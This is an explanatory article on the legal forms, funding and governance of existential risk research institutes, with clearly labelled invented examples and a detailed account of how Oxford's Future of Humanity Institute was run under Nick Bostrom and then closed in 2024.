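# Leadership and Governance of Existential Risk Research Institutes

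## What existential risk institutes are and how they are governed

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Since 2000, a small group of research institutes, most of them in Britain and the United States, has focused mainly on these risks. Their researchers study engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Some institutes are part of universities and others are independent charities, which greatly affects who can appoint or remove a director.

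The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes a collapse with no recovery, even if many people live through it, but not a conventional world war, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. *Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) also counts some dystopias. Philosophers still argue over the wording. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveyed definitions based on lost potential and on lost expected value, and found it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". Saying what humanity stands to lose requires a view of what its future could be worth, which probably helps explain why philosophers founded or co-founded several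 of the institutes.

The oldest of them is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. It first aimed to speed up artificial intelligence and only later studied its dangers. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2018. The academic field of existential risk studies remains small. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched the Scopus database for "existential risk" and found 455 documents up to 2024. They found no institute in Asia or Africa with an explicit focus on the subject.

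Much of the money came from people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its members first focused on global poverty, but many then moved to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. They reasoned that most of the people who will ever live have not yet been born. Beard and Torres (2024) trace in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* how the movement's resources supported the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI and helped found CSER and the Future of Life Institute. They estimate that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of several institutes.

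### Two legal forms

A university research centre usually has no legal identity of its own. Oxford is a single legal person, which the University of Oxford's *Preface* to its statutes calls a "lay corporation", and a research centre within it signs nothing in its own name. The host university employs the researchers, provides the rooms, holds the grant money and accounts for it to the auditors. The centre also has no trustees, the people charity law holds responsible. At Cambridge, according to Wikiwand's *Cambridge University Council*, the trustees are the members of the University Council, who are responsible for the whole university.

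A centre's director therefore works with delegated authority, often several levels below the university's governing body. Under the University of Nottingham's *Section 7*, which is typical, the governing council may delegate most of its powers but must itself appoint the vice-chancellor and approve the budget. Oxford's council delegates to divisions, each covering a broad subject area. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002* (2002), each division's board oversees fundraising and relations with outside funders in its area, so a director who has won over a donor must still satisfy the division. At Cambridge, CSER belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which dates from 2023 and contains two other centres, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* page. The institute adds a layer of management between CSER's director and the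 university.

Universities also tend to create centres for a limited time. Under the University of Auckland's *Research Centres Policy*, a senior sponsor issues a letter that sets the new centre's objectives, milestones and annual budget for an "approval term". The University of Regina in Canada asks founders to propose measures of a centre's success, and the first measure it suggests is external funding. Under rules like these, a centre that loses its donors has a weak case at its next review, even if its papers are good.

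An independent nonprofit is its own legal person. It has its own payroll and bank account, and it can go bankrupt. Its governing board is legally responsible for it and can normally appoint and dismiss its head. The bylaws of Hebrew College (2024), a small American college with no connection to existential risk, give an ordinary list of such a board's powers: to elect, evaluate and remove the president, and to deal with budgets, restricted gifts and the audit. In Britain many charities are also companies, and their board members have two legal roles at once. Under the New Model Institute for Technology and Engineering's *Articles of Association* (2021), for example, each board member is both a company director and a charity trustee. (A "director" in this sense is somebody who sits on the board, and need not run anything.)

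The two forms also differ in what an outsider can find out. Most American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, which lists their board members, best-paid staff, income and spending. Registered charities in England file reports and accounts with the Charity Commission. Universities publish rules and accounts for the whole institution, but a centre with ten staff may not appear in the accounts. An outsider can therefore usually read the rules for appointing a centre's director, but may not be able to find out who funded the centre last year.

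### Posts and boards

The director of a university centre is normally an academic and often also holds a professorship or another university post. One example is the director of CRASSH, the University of Cambridge's research centre for the arts, humanities and social sciences. Under the university's 2019 ordinances, the General Board, a central university body, appoints the director on the recommendation of a management committee. The director runs the centre "under the general control" of that committee, which supervises the staff, administers the funds and sends yearly estimates to the General Board. The director may choose research topics with the committee's approval.

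In a nonprofit, the executive director is usually the chief executive, who hires staff, spends within the budget and reports to the board. In a university centre, the title more often belongs to a second person who manages staff and money while an academic director leads the research. A founder-director is someone who founded an institute and runs it, whatever their formal title.

A principal investigator is the researcher who leads a funded project and answers to the funder for it. In a centre with four large grants and four principal investigators, the director may have little say over how three of them spend their money. The chair of a board leads its meetings and has no staff to manage, but the chair of a governing board is the closest thing a nonprofit's head has to a boss.

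An advisory board has no power to appoint, dismiss or spend. According to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Governance* page, its Management Board meets three times a year and appoints an Advisory Board to comment on long-term strategy and act as a "sounding board". The Management Board can approve the institute's business plan, but this power is delegated by the university, which keeps legal responsibility. The famous names on institute websites are often advisers. CSER's have included Elon Musk and the philosopher Peter Singer, whose advisory roles gave them no vote on who ran the centre.

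### Fixed terms and restricted money

A fixed-term post ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. At the Gurdon Institute, a Cambridge laboratory for cancer and developmental biology, the same ordinances allow the General Board to appoint a director for no more than five years at a time. The director therefore needs active support every few years to stay in the post, and opponents can simply let the term expire.

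Dismissal is much harder. *Part IV Miscellaneous and General* of the Education Reform Act 1988 aimed to make British universities adopt statutes allowing them to dismiss academics for redundancy or good cause. The Oxford University Gazette's *Voting on Legislative Proposal* explains that Oxford's version, Statute XII, protects academic and research staff and administrators from grade 6 upwards, and permits dismissal for redundancy, for good cause or on medical grounds. Oxford seems to have rarely used this process to force a redundancy. In a flysheet in the Oxford University Gazette (2024), campaigners against one such redundancy wrote that nobody had asked Congregation, the university's assembly of staff, to authorise a redundancy procedure since the 1988 Act. The campaigners had an interest in the outcome, but the university could easily have checked their claim.

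A university can avoid most of the redundancy procedure by letting a fixed-term contract run out. The staff union UCU publishes a model statute from 2003 that covers the non-renewal of fixed-term contracts in a separate clause, outside the redundancy rules. In the accompanying notes, UCU explains that a university's council must pass a resolution before anyone can start selecting staff for redundancy. A university on this model would need a vote of its governing body to make a permanent researcher redundant, but not to let a three-year contract lapse.

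A professor who directs a centre at the University of Oxford could also lose the directorship and remain a professor. Under *Statute XII*, the university's ordinary personnel procedures apply to the removal of someone from an office that is not their only substantive employment there.

Funding also limits what a director can do. A restricted grant can be spent only on the purpose the donor names. Since most grants last only a few years, universities commonly hire researchers on contracts that end when the grant does. A director may therefore have almost nothing to spend on a new idea, even if the centre has a large income.

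Some funders also have a formal say in governance. The Gurdon Institute's management committee has at most thirteen seats, five of which are linked to its two big charitable funders, Cancer Research UK and the Wellcome Trust. Two go to the heads of the sections named after the funders, and the General Board fills the other three after consulting the charity concerned. The committee also sends both charities its annual report. More commonly, a funder has no seat on any governing body and relies on the conditions of the grant and on the director's knowledge that it will come up for renewal.

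### Four questions to put to any institute

Four questions bring out most of what matters about control of an institute:

1. Who appoints the head?
2. Who can dismiss the head?
3. Who pays?
4. Who can close the place?

Each has an answer in the rules and another in practice, and the two can be far apart.

The Marram Centre at the University of Wexbridge, both invented for this example, has ten staff and an annual budget of £1.2 million. The university contributes £120,000, which covers the rooms and part of the director's salary. A foundation gives £780,000 a year for three years, restricted to research on pandemics. A public research council provides the remaining £300,000 for a study of nuclear winter, and the director is not the principal investigator.

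The faculty appoints the director for five years, on the advice of a management committee. The centre's advisory board, which includes two Nobel laureates, has no part in the appointment. The faculty can remove the director by declining to renew the appointment, but the university would have to show redundancy or good cause to end the director's professorship. If the director wants to hire two people to work on artificial intelligence, at a cost of £140,000 a year, the director must find a new donor and the university must agree to take the money. The director may not spend any of the £1.08 million from outside on these posts, and the university's share is already spent.

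Under Wexbridge's rules, a university committee that reviews the centre every five years decides whether to close it. The foundation could achieve nearly the same result sooner by not renewing its grant, and the faculty could do so by refusing to approve new staff contracts. Eight of the ten staff have contracts that end within three years, and only the university can issue new ones. Without new contracts, the centre would shrink to two people even if a donor were willing to fund more, because a donor's money can reach the staff only through the university's payroll.

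The Saltmarsh Institute, an invented example, is a California nonprofit that spends $3 million a year. Its five board members are the founder-director, two friends who helped start the institute, a wealthy donor and an outside professor. One foundation gives it $2.1 million a year in unrestricted grants. Another $600,000 comes from restricted grants and $300,000 from small donors.

The board formally appoints the head, but the founder chose the first board and the board fills its own vacancies, so control over the appointment traces back to the founder. Dismissing the head takes three of the five votes. If the founder may vote and both friends stay loyal, the donor and the professor can do nothing except resign. Some nonprofits guard against this. The Open Music Initiative's *Bylaws* (2019), for instance, bar the executive director from serving on the board. If Saltmarsh adopted that rule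 and gave the founder's seat to a second outside professor, the three outsiders could dismiss the founder without either friend's vote.

The foundation pays 70% of the institute's bills but has no vote. Because its money is unrestricted, the founder needs only the board's permission to start work on artificial intelligence. If the foundation withdrew its funding, Saltmarsh would run short by $2.1 million a year, and its savings of $1.5 million would keep the present staff for a little over eight months. Only the board could voluntarily dissolve the institute, and it would then have to transfer any remaining assets to another charitable purpose. The state's attorney general can go to court over misuse of charitable money, and the federal tax authority can withdraw the institute's tax exemption, but neither can replace a founder for poor management alone.

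## The Future of Humanity Institute under Nick Bostrom

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Nick Bostrom directed it from its opening in 2005 until its closure in 2024. It began with Bostrom and three researchers and grew to about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic.

The fullest accounts of how the institute worked are by Anders Sandberg and Tom Ough. Sandberg joined in January 2006, stayed to the end and wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He warns that the report is neither unbiased nor complete, and it is best read as a loyal insider's testimony. Ough, a journalist with no stake in the institute, interviewed Bostrom and many former staff for a magazine article and then a book. However, the chair of the philosophy faculty declined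 an interview and the university answered detailed questions with a short general statement, so both accounts contain little of the faculty's side.

### A three-year project

FHI's first funding came from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur turned futurist who had written more than 100 books. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. The gift set up the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which supports research on large global problems. Even with later extensions, FHI's share came to only £1.3 million by 2012, less than 2% of the gift.

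Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty. He had degrees in philosophy and had also studied physics and computational neuroscience. He was a transhumanist, someone who hopes to use technology to radically improve human bodies and extend lifespans. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that Martin planned to fund research about the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. FHI staff liked to tell a neater story, in which the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner and he won Martin over by talking about existential risk. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point and that he could no longer recall the order of the dinners.

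The grant was enough to fund a few people for three years. Bostrom named the institute and ran it, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists no other director. He also led several of the programmes that developed around it, including, from 2011, a Martin School programme on the impacts of future technology and, from 2015, a centre for research on AI strategy.

Bostrom's position as director was much like that of a nonprofit's founder, except that he did not control the organisation that employed his staff. The Martin School provided the early money and, under its director, Ian Goldin, pressed its institutes to explain how their research could change the world. The philosophy faculty housed FHI administratively, and people from the faculty sat on the panels that chose its researchers. FHI had no governing board of its own to hold Bostrom accountable or to argue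 with Oxford on his behalf.

### Hiring the senior staff

Bostrom told Ough that he wanted "brainpower especially" and a willingness to work on questions for which nobody yet had a clear method. Several early recruits came from circles he already moved in. He and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm and had been working on an exhibition about the brain. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), faculty staff interviewed him in Oxford. He explained some neuroscience, mentioned a talent for web design and was hired. When he arrived, he moved into the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, where Bostrom already lodged and collected the other lodgers' rent.

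Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, was another of Bostrom's first choices. The two published a paper together in 2006, and Ord later co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise a tenth of their income to charities they consider effective. Eric Drexler, an engineer famous for early work on nanotechnology, had also been an Extropian. Ord, Drexler and Sandberg all stayed until the institute closed.

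Later appointments followed the research more closely. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on artificial intelligence grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). While he was writing it, FHI hired its first technical researchers on AI safety: Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017 to set up a programme on the governance of AI. The programme's team became FHI's largest before leaving the university in 2021.

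Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has a doctorate in mathematics, according to Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page, worked with Ord from 2014 on a policy project shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2018 he launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two years at the institute. Sandberg explains that applicants for ordinary posts often seemed too narrow, so FHI started the programme to train the kind of researcher it could not find.

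Bostrom never had full control over hiring. In the early years, Sandberg writes, FHI had to hire people whose work would make sense to the outside faculty members on the appointment panels. Later, appointments of senior candidates whose home discipline belonged to another faculty were "nearly impossible to arrange".

Sandberg also writes that Oxford's rules made it impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, by which he means a postdoctoral post at an elite university. He argues that this requirement works against minorities, and that in some instances it "practically blocked" FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

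He offers only his own statement as evidence that this happened. He does not identify the rule, say how many candidates it affected or when, or name the groups they belonged to. The mechanism is plausible, because a university that recruits only from elite postdocs will reproduce whatever imbalances exist among them. But "impossible" is too strong. In 2016 FHI hired Piers Millett as a senior research fellow in biosecurity, after more than a decade of work connected with the Biological Weapons Convention, and Dafoe's appointment a year later shows that a senior social scientist could be hired.

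A competing explanation is that an institute that finds its early staff through a mailing list and a shared movement may end up with a narrow group whatever the university's rules are. FHI knew it had a problem of some kind. When it announced a new grant in 2017, it especially encouraged applications from "demographic groups that are currently underrepresented at FHI". A list of the people FHI wanted and Oxford turned down, with the reasons, would show how much the rules mattered. Without one, Sandberg's claim is a credible report that some such cases occurred, though he was writing as Oxford closed the institute and had little reason to be generous to the university.

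### Who paid, and what the money allowed

Sandberg gives the most detailed account of FHI's income. The table lists the main sums, with the purpose of each.

| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through the Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Starting and maintaining the institute |
| Martin School's future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change |
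| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Shared weaknesses in insurers' risk models |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76m | Donations to FHI |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | Research on AI safety and strategy |
| European Research Council | 2015 | €2m | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | Reserves and junior staff |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3m | Training, biosecurity and AI governance |

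Sandberg attributes 60% of the funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors. Those shares roughly fit the first four rows, which add up to about £4.2 million, but they leave out the two 2015 grants and an earlier European Union grant. In early 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) put FHI's income at around £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants. By then the institute depended much less on Martin's money than the 60% figure suggests.

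Martin's grants let Bostrom choose large questions but paid for only a very small team, so FHI also took on work for academic funders. From 2006 to 2008 it was part of an EU project on the ethics of human enhancement, which required it to deliver specific research on improving human thinking. Sandberg recalls producing this work while keeping some protected time for "the core questions that we were really interested in". He admits that FHI did some of its research in those years mainly to satisfy a grant.

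Amlin paid FHI to study a specific risk. Insurers rely on the same few computer models of hurricanes and other catastrophes, so one mistake in a model could hurt all of them at once. By 2015, FHI researchers had produced a system for scoring this risk. The contract let Bostrom employ more people, but it committed them to a subject that Sandberg calls "not a natural fit" for the institute, and FHI later passed the work to another Oxford group.

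FHI put £1 million of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant into its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, a little more than a year's spending. Before then, Bostrom often had to make job offers conditional on the success of a pending grant application. With the larger reserves, he could make firm offers and keep researchers on between grants.

The 2018 gift was the largest in the history of the philosophy faculty, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). It let FHI launch the Research Scholars Programme, fund up to eight doctoral students and expand its biosecurity and AI governance teams. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's funding as unrestricted, which is true of the 2017 reserves but misleading for the 2018 gift. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, shows that the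 largest portions were assigned to Cotton-Barratt's training programme, biosecurity and AI governance.

Open Philanthropy also set a hiring condition, which turned out to matter more. It committed only £6 million at the start and made the rest contingent on hiring, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) announcement at the time. More than half of the money therefore depended on new appointments, which FHI could not make without the university. By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed about $12.3 million, or some £9.4 million at $1.30 to the pound. Sandberg writes that a large part of the gift was never spent, because the faculty had too few administrators to process appointments and then, from 2020, froze hiring.

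Open Philanthropy awarded a further $3.1 million for the research scholars in 2021 and sent $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures, a charity outside the university. Money sent this way could pay for some help running the institute, but the researchers were still Oxford employees.

### How Bostrom ran the institute

Bostrom wanted researchers to have as few distractions as possible. They had no teaching duties, and over time they came under less pressure to publish in the usual journals. The offices were cramped and ugly, but one central room had whiteboards almost all the way round, and staff left good arguments up for days. Most meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research, and very few were about planning or organisation. Sandberg writes that "structure, process, plans, and hierarchy were given minimal weight", and adds that this sometimes backfired.

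When the money arrived, staff could set up their own research groups with wide autonomy and little supervision. Bostrom usually came in during the afternoon and worked into the small hours, and colleagues avoided disturbing him. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts and was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she knocked on his door seven or eight times in five years. Bostrom also kept a score for the institute's progress on a whiteboard. The number rose over the years and fell after setbacks, but he never explained how he calculated it.

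Open Philanthropy, his largest donor, noticed the lack of supervision early. When it explained its 2017 grant, it praised Bostrom as an unusually original thinker and said that a main reason for the grant was the chance of increasing his own output. It was also concerned that FHI's junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior figure, and thought they might choose or carry out projects better with more guidance. It added that extra money might achieve less and less, because so much of FHI's best work was Bostrom's and he already had funding. Open Philanthropy accepted that he had chosen to divide his time this way and did not think the choice necessarily unreasonable, and it gave far more the following year.

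Bostrom relied on short contracts instead of close management, hiring new researchers for two or three years. According to Sandberg, dismissing someone at Oxford was "basically impossible", so letting a contract expire was the only way to part with people who did not fit. Short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual candidates. Sandberg estimates from memory that "maybe about 30%" of those hired were offered an extension.

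If the estimate is about right, roughly seven in ten recruits left within about three years. Sandberg thinks the system selected people who loved the work over people who wanted a career. It probably also put off good candidates who needed a secure job, although he does not discuss them. The turnover meant FHI had to keep recruiting just to stay the same size, which made it very vulnerable when the faculty stopped it from hiring.

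A small operations staff did much of the work that a conventional institute would give to managers and committees. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was the administrator before leaving to become the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, volunteered for basic office tasks. Under Oxford's pay rules, FHI could offer such people only a fraction of what they might have earned elsewhere. Bostrom recalled admiringly that Singh had worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. Relying on such effort made the arrangement fragile, because few successors would be willing to do the same.

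Sandberg believes that the best operations staff were those who understood the research, and many of them joined the discussions and helped write papers. But he concedes that an organisation of 40 people cannot run on the informal habits of a group of four. FHI needed to add structure and delegate as it grew, he writes, and "in my opinion we somewhat failed".

### The 2021 resignation letter

Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 and explained why in a letter to Bostrom, which he also shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. He later showed the letter to Ough, who describes its tone as gentle and its substance as serious.

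Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom was bad at delegating and disinclined to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university, and that FHI had suffered for it.

The letter eventually reached the philosophy faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom told Ough it was well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm". He attributed it to a culture of extreme openness among effective altruists and said it "set us back administratively by about a year". His complaint is about who saw the letter, and in the remarks Ough reports, he does not say whether the criticisms were right.

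Other evidence suggests that they largely were. Open Philanthropy had raised the lack of guidance four years earlier, while explaining why it wanted to fund FHI. Sandberg, who admired Bostrom, lists delegation and relations with the faculty among the institute's failures. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of FHI's work, spoke to Ough of Bostrom's "autocratic leadership". Her description is compatible with FHI having so little hierarchy, because researchers could choose what to study while decisions about the institute itself stayed with a director who was hard to reach.

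Cotton-Barratt also had few places to take his concerns. In a nonprofit, a senior staff member who had lost confidence in the director could have gone to the board chair. At FHI, Bostrom answered only to the university, and mainly to the faculty, which was already in dispute with the institute, so a complaint there could have harmed everyone who worked for Bostrom. Senior staff discussed leaving him in charge of research and giving management to a chief executive, but never made the change.

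In 2024, Cotton-Barratt told Ough that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI", and that he had written the letter in the hope of improving it. It is hard to judge whether the letter really set the institute back a year, because the faculty had already frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, months before it could have seen the letter.

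## How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The University of Oxford took more than three years to close the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew its staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford has said very little about why. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who lost their jobs, so the order of events is better evidence than any account of Oxford's motives.

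### The freeze

FHI's relations with the faculty were already poor before 2020. Several staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became faculty chair in 2018. Timpson chose not to comment. Also in 2018, FHI won its largest grant and began recruiting many more junior researchers, so any new chair would have faced a much more demanding institute. In 2019, FHI's staff listed possible threats to its survival in a shared document. Ough reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) that many of them named some form of administrative trouble, such as a hiring freeze.

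Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university, while Sandberg attributes it to the faculty. Oxford has not publicly explained it. Nobody lost a job immediately, but FHI's short contracts ran out and the institute could not replace the people who left. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg wrote that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". The university sometimes negotiated exceptions, but by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size, partly because its AI governance team had left to become an independent organisation.

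The operations staff shrank too. When Tanya Singh left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Sandberg adds that FHI lost the ability to update its own website that year.

Administrative obstacles could also stop work that a donor had offered to fund. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project that forecast the first wave of Covid-19, and he wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world before a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money. But the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

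FHI tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give the institute more autonomy. Ough doesn't date the request but mentions it just before describing Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation in August 2021. Staff told Ough that the request was badly received. A funder was a poor substitute for FHI having its own board, because a university may well feel that its independence is threatened when a donor asks it to change how it runs a department.

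### The 1996 email and Bostrom's suspension

In 1996, Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, joined a discussion about offensive ways of speaking on the Extropians' mailing list. According to *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, he wrote that he liked repugnant statements as long as they were logically correct. He gave the example that black people are more stupid than white people, a sentence he said he liked and thought true. He added that he did not dislike black people, but that from what he had read he thought they probably had a lower average IQ. He then used a racial slur to convey what he thought most people would hear in the sentence. He argued that such bluntness could put off people outside the list and damage the speaker.

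Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, found the email in the list's archive. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archive, and on 9 January 2023 he published the email himself with an apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter.

In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and his use of the slur repulsive, and wrote that he had apologised within 24 hours in 1996. He also wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now", but did not reconcile this with his statement at the time that he thought the sentence true. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and healthcare leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and left the question to others. The apology began with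 a warning about "smear campaigns", listed charities he had supported, and defended parents' right to use some genetic technologies.

Some of the criticism came from effective altruists. *Linkpost*, a post on the movement's online forum, criticised the apology as damage control that paid too little attention to the people it addressed, and called the passage on genetics a "dog-whistle". After some readers asked which statement in the apology was wrong, *Does EA understand how to apologize for things* replied that people do not judge an apology by its scientific accuracy, and ranked this one among the worst its writer had seen.

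Bostrom also had defenders. In a comment on *A personal response to Nick Bostrom’s Apology for an Old Email*, a reader who identified as black and Nigerian thought slightly better of him for not replacing his real views with more acceptable ones. Both the defence and the criticism depend on reading Bostrom in much the same way, as having declined to rule out a genetic explanation. Torres and others took the episode as evidence for a wider charge that longtermism has roots in eugenics.

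The university announced an investigation and, before completing it, condemned the views "in the strongest terms possible". On 13 January the philosophy faculty rejected the views and the language. Deborah Ogunnoiki, who described herself to Cherwell as a black philosophy student, said the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its black students.

The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any work for FHI. According to former staff, it also refused to discuss the institute's future with them, because that was a matter for the director. Nobody else seems to have had the authority to speak for FHI, so for several months the institute had no one who could negotiate with the university.

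On 10 August 2023, the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He added an excerpt from its findings to the apology. In the excerpt, the university praises his reflection and "self-education" but does not mention the evidence the investigators considered. He then returned to his duties.

### The rescue plans

FHI's senior staff spent much of this period looking for a way to save it. Appointing a chief executive to manage it, while Bostrom continued to lead research, might have repaired some of the relationships he had neglected. But a chief executive would still have needed the faculty's permission to hire anyone, and after 2020 the faculty had little reason to trust a manager Bostrom had chosen.

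Staff also considered moving FHI to one of Oxford's colleges, which govern themselves and have their own money. They discussed a transfer with the physics faculty too, and suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging it. Ough reports this suspicion but gives no evidence for it. The physics faculty may simply not have wanted to take on a shrinking institute that was in dispute with its host and worked mostly on other subjects.

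Staff also considered leaving the university, as the AI governance team had done in 2021. The remaining staff were reluctant because they valued their association with Oxford, which had helped make an odd field respectable. Leaving would also have meant negotiating over grant money that the university held.

Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when the institute was at its largest and could have left Oxford with a full team. Staff instead spent years trying to keep the Oxford name, and each year made leaving harder. By 2023 the institute would have had to rebuild almost from nothing, with a director who had just spent months under investigation.

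### What Oxford said

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote in its closing statement that the philosophy faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This spared the university a redundancy procedure. Some staff did not know what would happen to the institute. In March 2024, a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer.

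Oxford's public explanations were brief. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI "after such consideration". The university gave the student newspaper Cherwell a different statement, published in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, which called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Both statements praised FHI's contribution to its field, but neither gave a reason for closing it.

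Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. When he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted him, but when Ough sent it detailed questions, it repeated the statement about research structures.

### What the staff said

Most of the staff blamed the faculty's bureaucracy. Bostrom spoke of "a pressure to conform" and "a death by bureaucracy". Sandberg said that rigid rules and slow decisions had suffocated a fast-moving institute. One small grant, he said, took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the freeze and other restrictions were meant to throttle their work.

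Several former staff also blamed FHI, and their admissions are credible because they had little to gain from them. Sandberg admits that FHI several times made serious mistakes when writing to other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how they would take the message. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff annoyed the university by using Gmail instead of its email system and by travelling without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a visitor, and the faculty had to pay the bill.

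Ó hÉigeartaigh has also described how easily some of these quarrels could be resolved. When he joined in 2011, his colleagues saw the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the administrator once a month to explain what FHI wanted, and found that nearly all of it was possible, though sometimes by a procedure FHI had not been following. The administrator soon worked overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that by FHI's last years the two sides may have been too entrenched for this to work. But the episode suggests that Oxford's rules were less of an obstacle than many staff believed, at least while FHI was small.

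A third explanation was that FHI did not belong in a philosophy department. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI had become larger than the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole and could either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours.

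A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected a grudge against effective altruism. At a pub gathering after FHI closed, Toby Ord told his colleagues that the closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that there was more than enough to cause it.

### Which explanations fit the dates

FHI had been under the freeze for about two years when FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in late 2022. The email became public about two months later. Neither event could have caused the freeze, but both could have influenced the decision in late 2023 not to renew contracts.

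FHI was exposed to the FTX scandal. It had shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism since 2021, and in the summer of 2022 some of its staff had travelled to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning large gifts to longtermist causes. However, the same philosophy faculty housed the Global Priorities Institute, which employed William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and stayed open until 2025. Ties to the movement were therefore not enough to make the faculty close an institute in 2024, though they may have reduced sympathy for FHI.

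The evidence about the email is less clear. Oxford's denial is known only through Bostrom, who had an obvious interest in repeating it. But the university cleared him a few months before the faculty made its decision, which would be odd if Oxford had wanted a pretext for getting rid of him. The clearest damage was indirect. The email embarrassed the faculty in front of its own students, and the suspension left FHI without its only negotiator for much of its last full year. The email probably made a rescue less likely without being the main reason for the closure.

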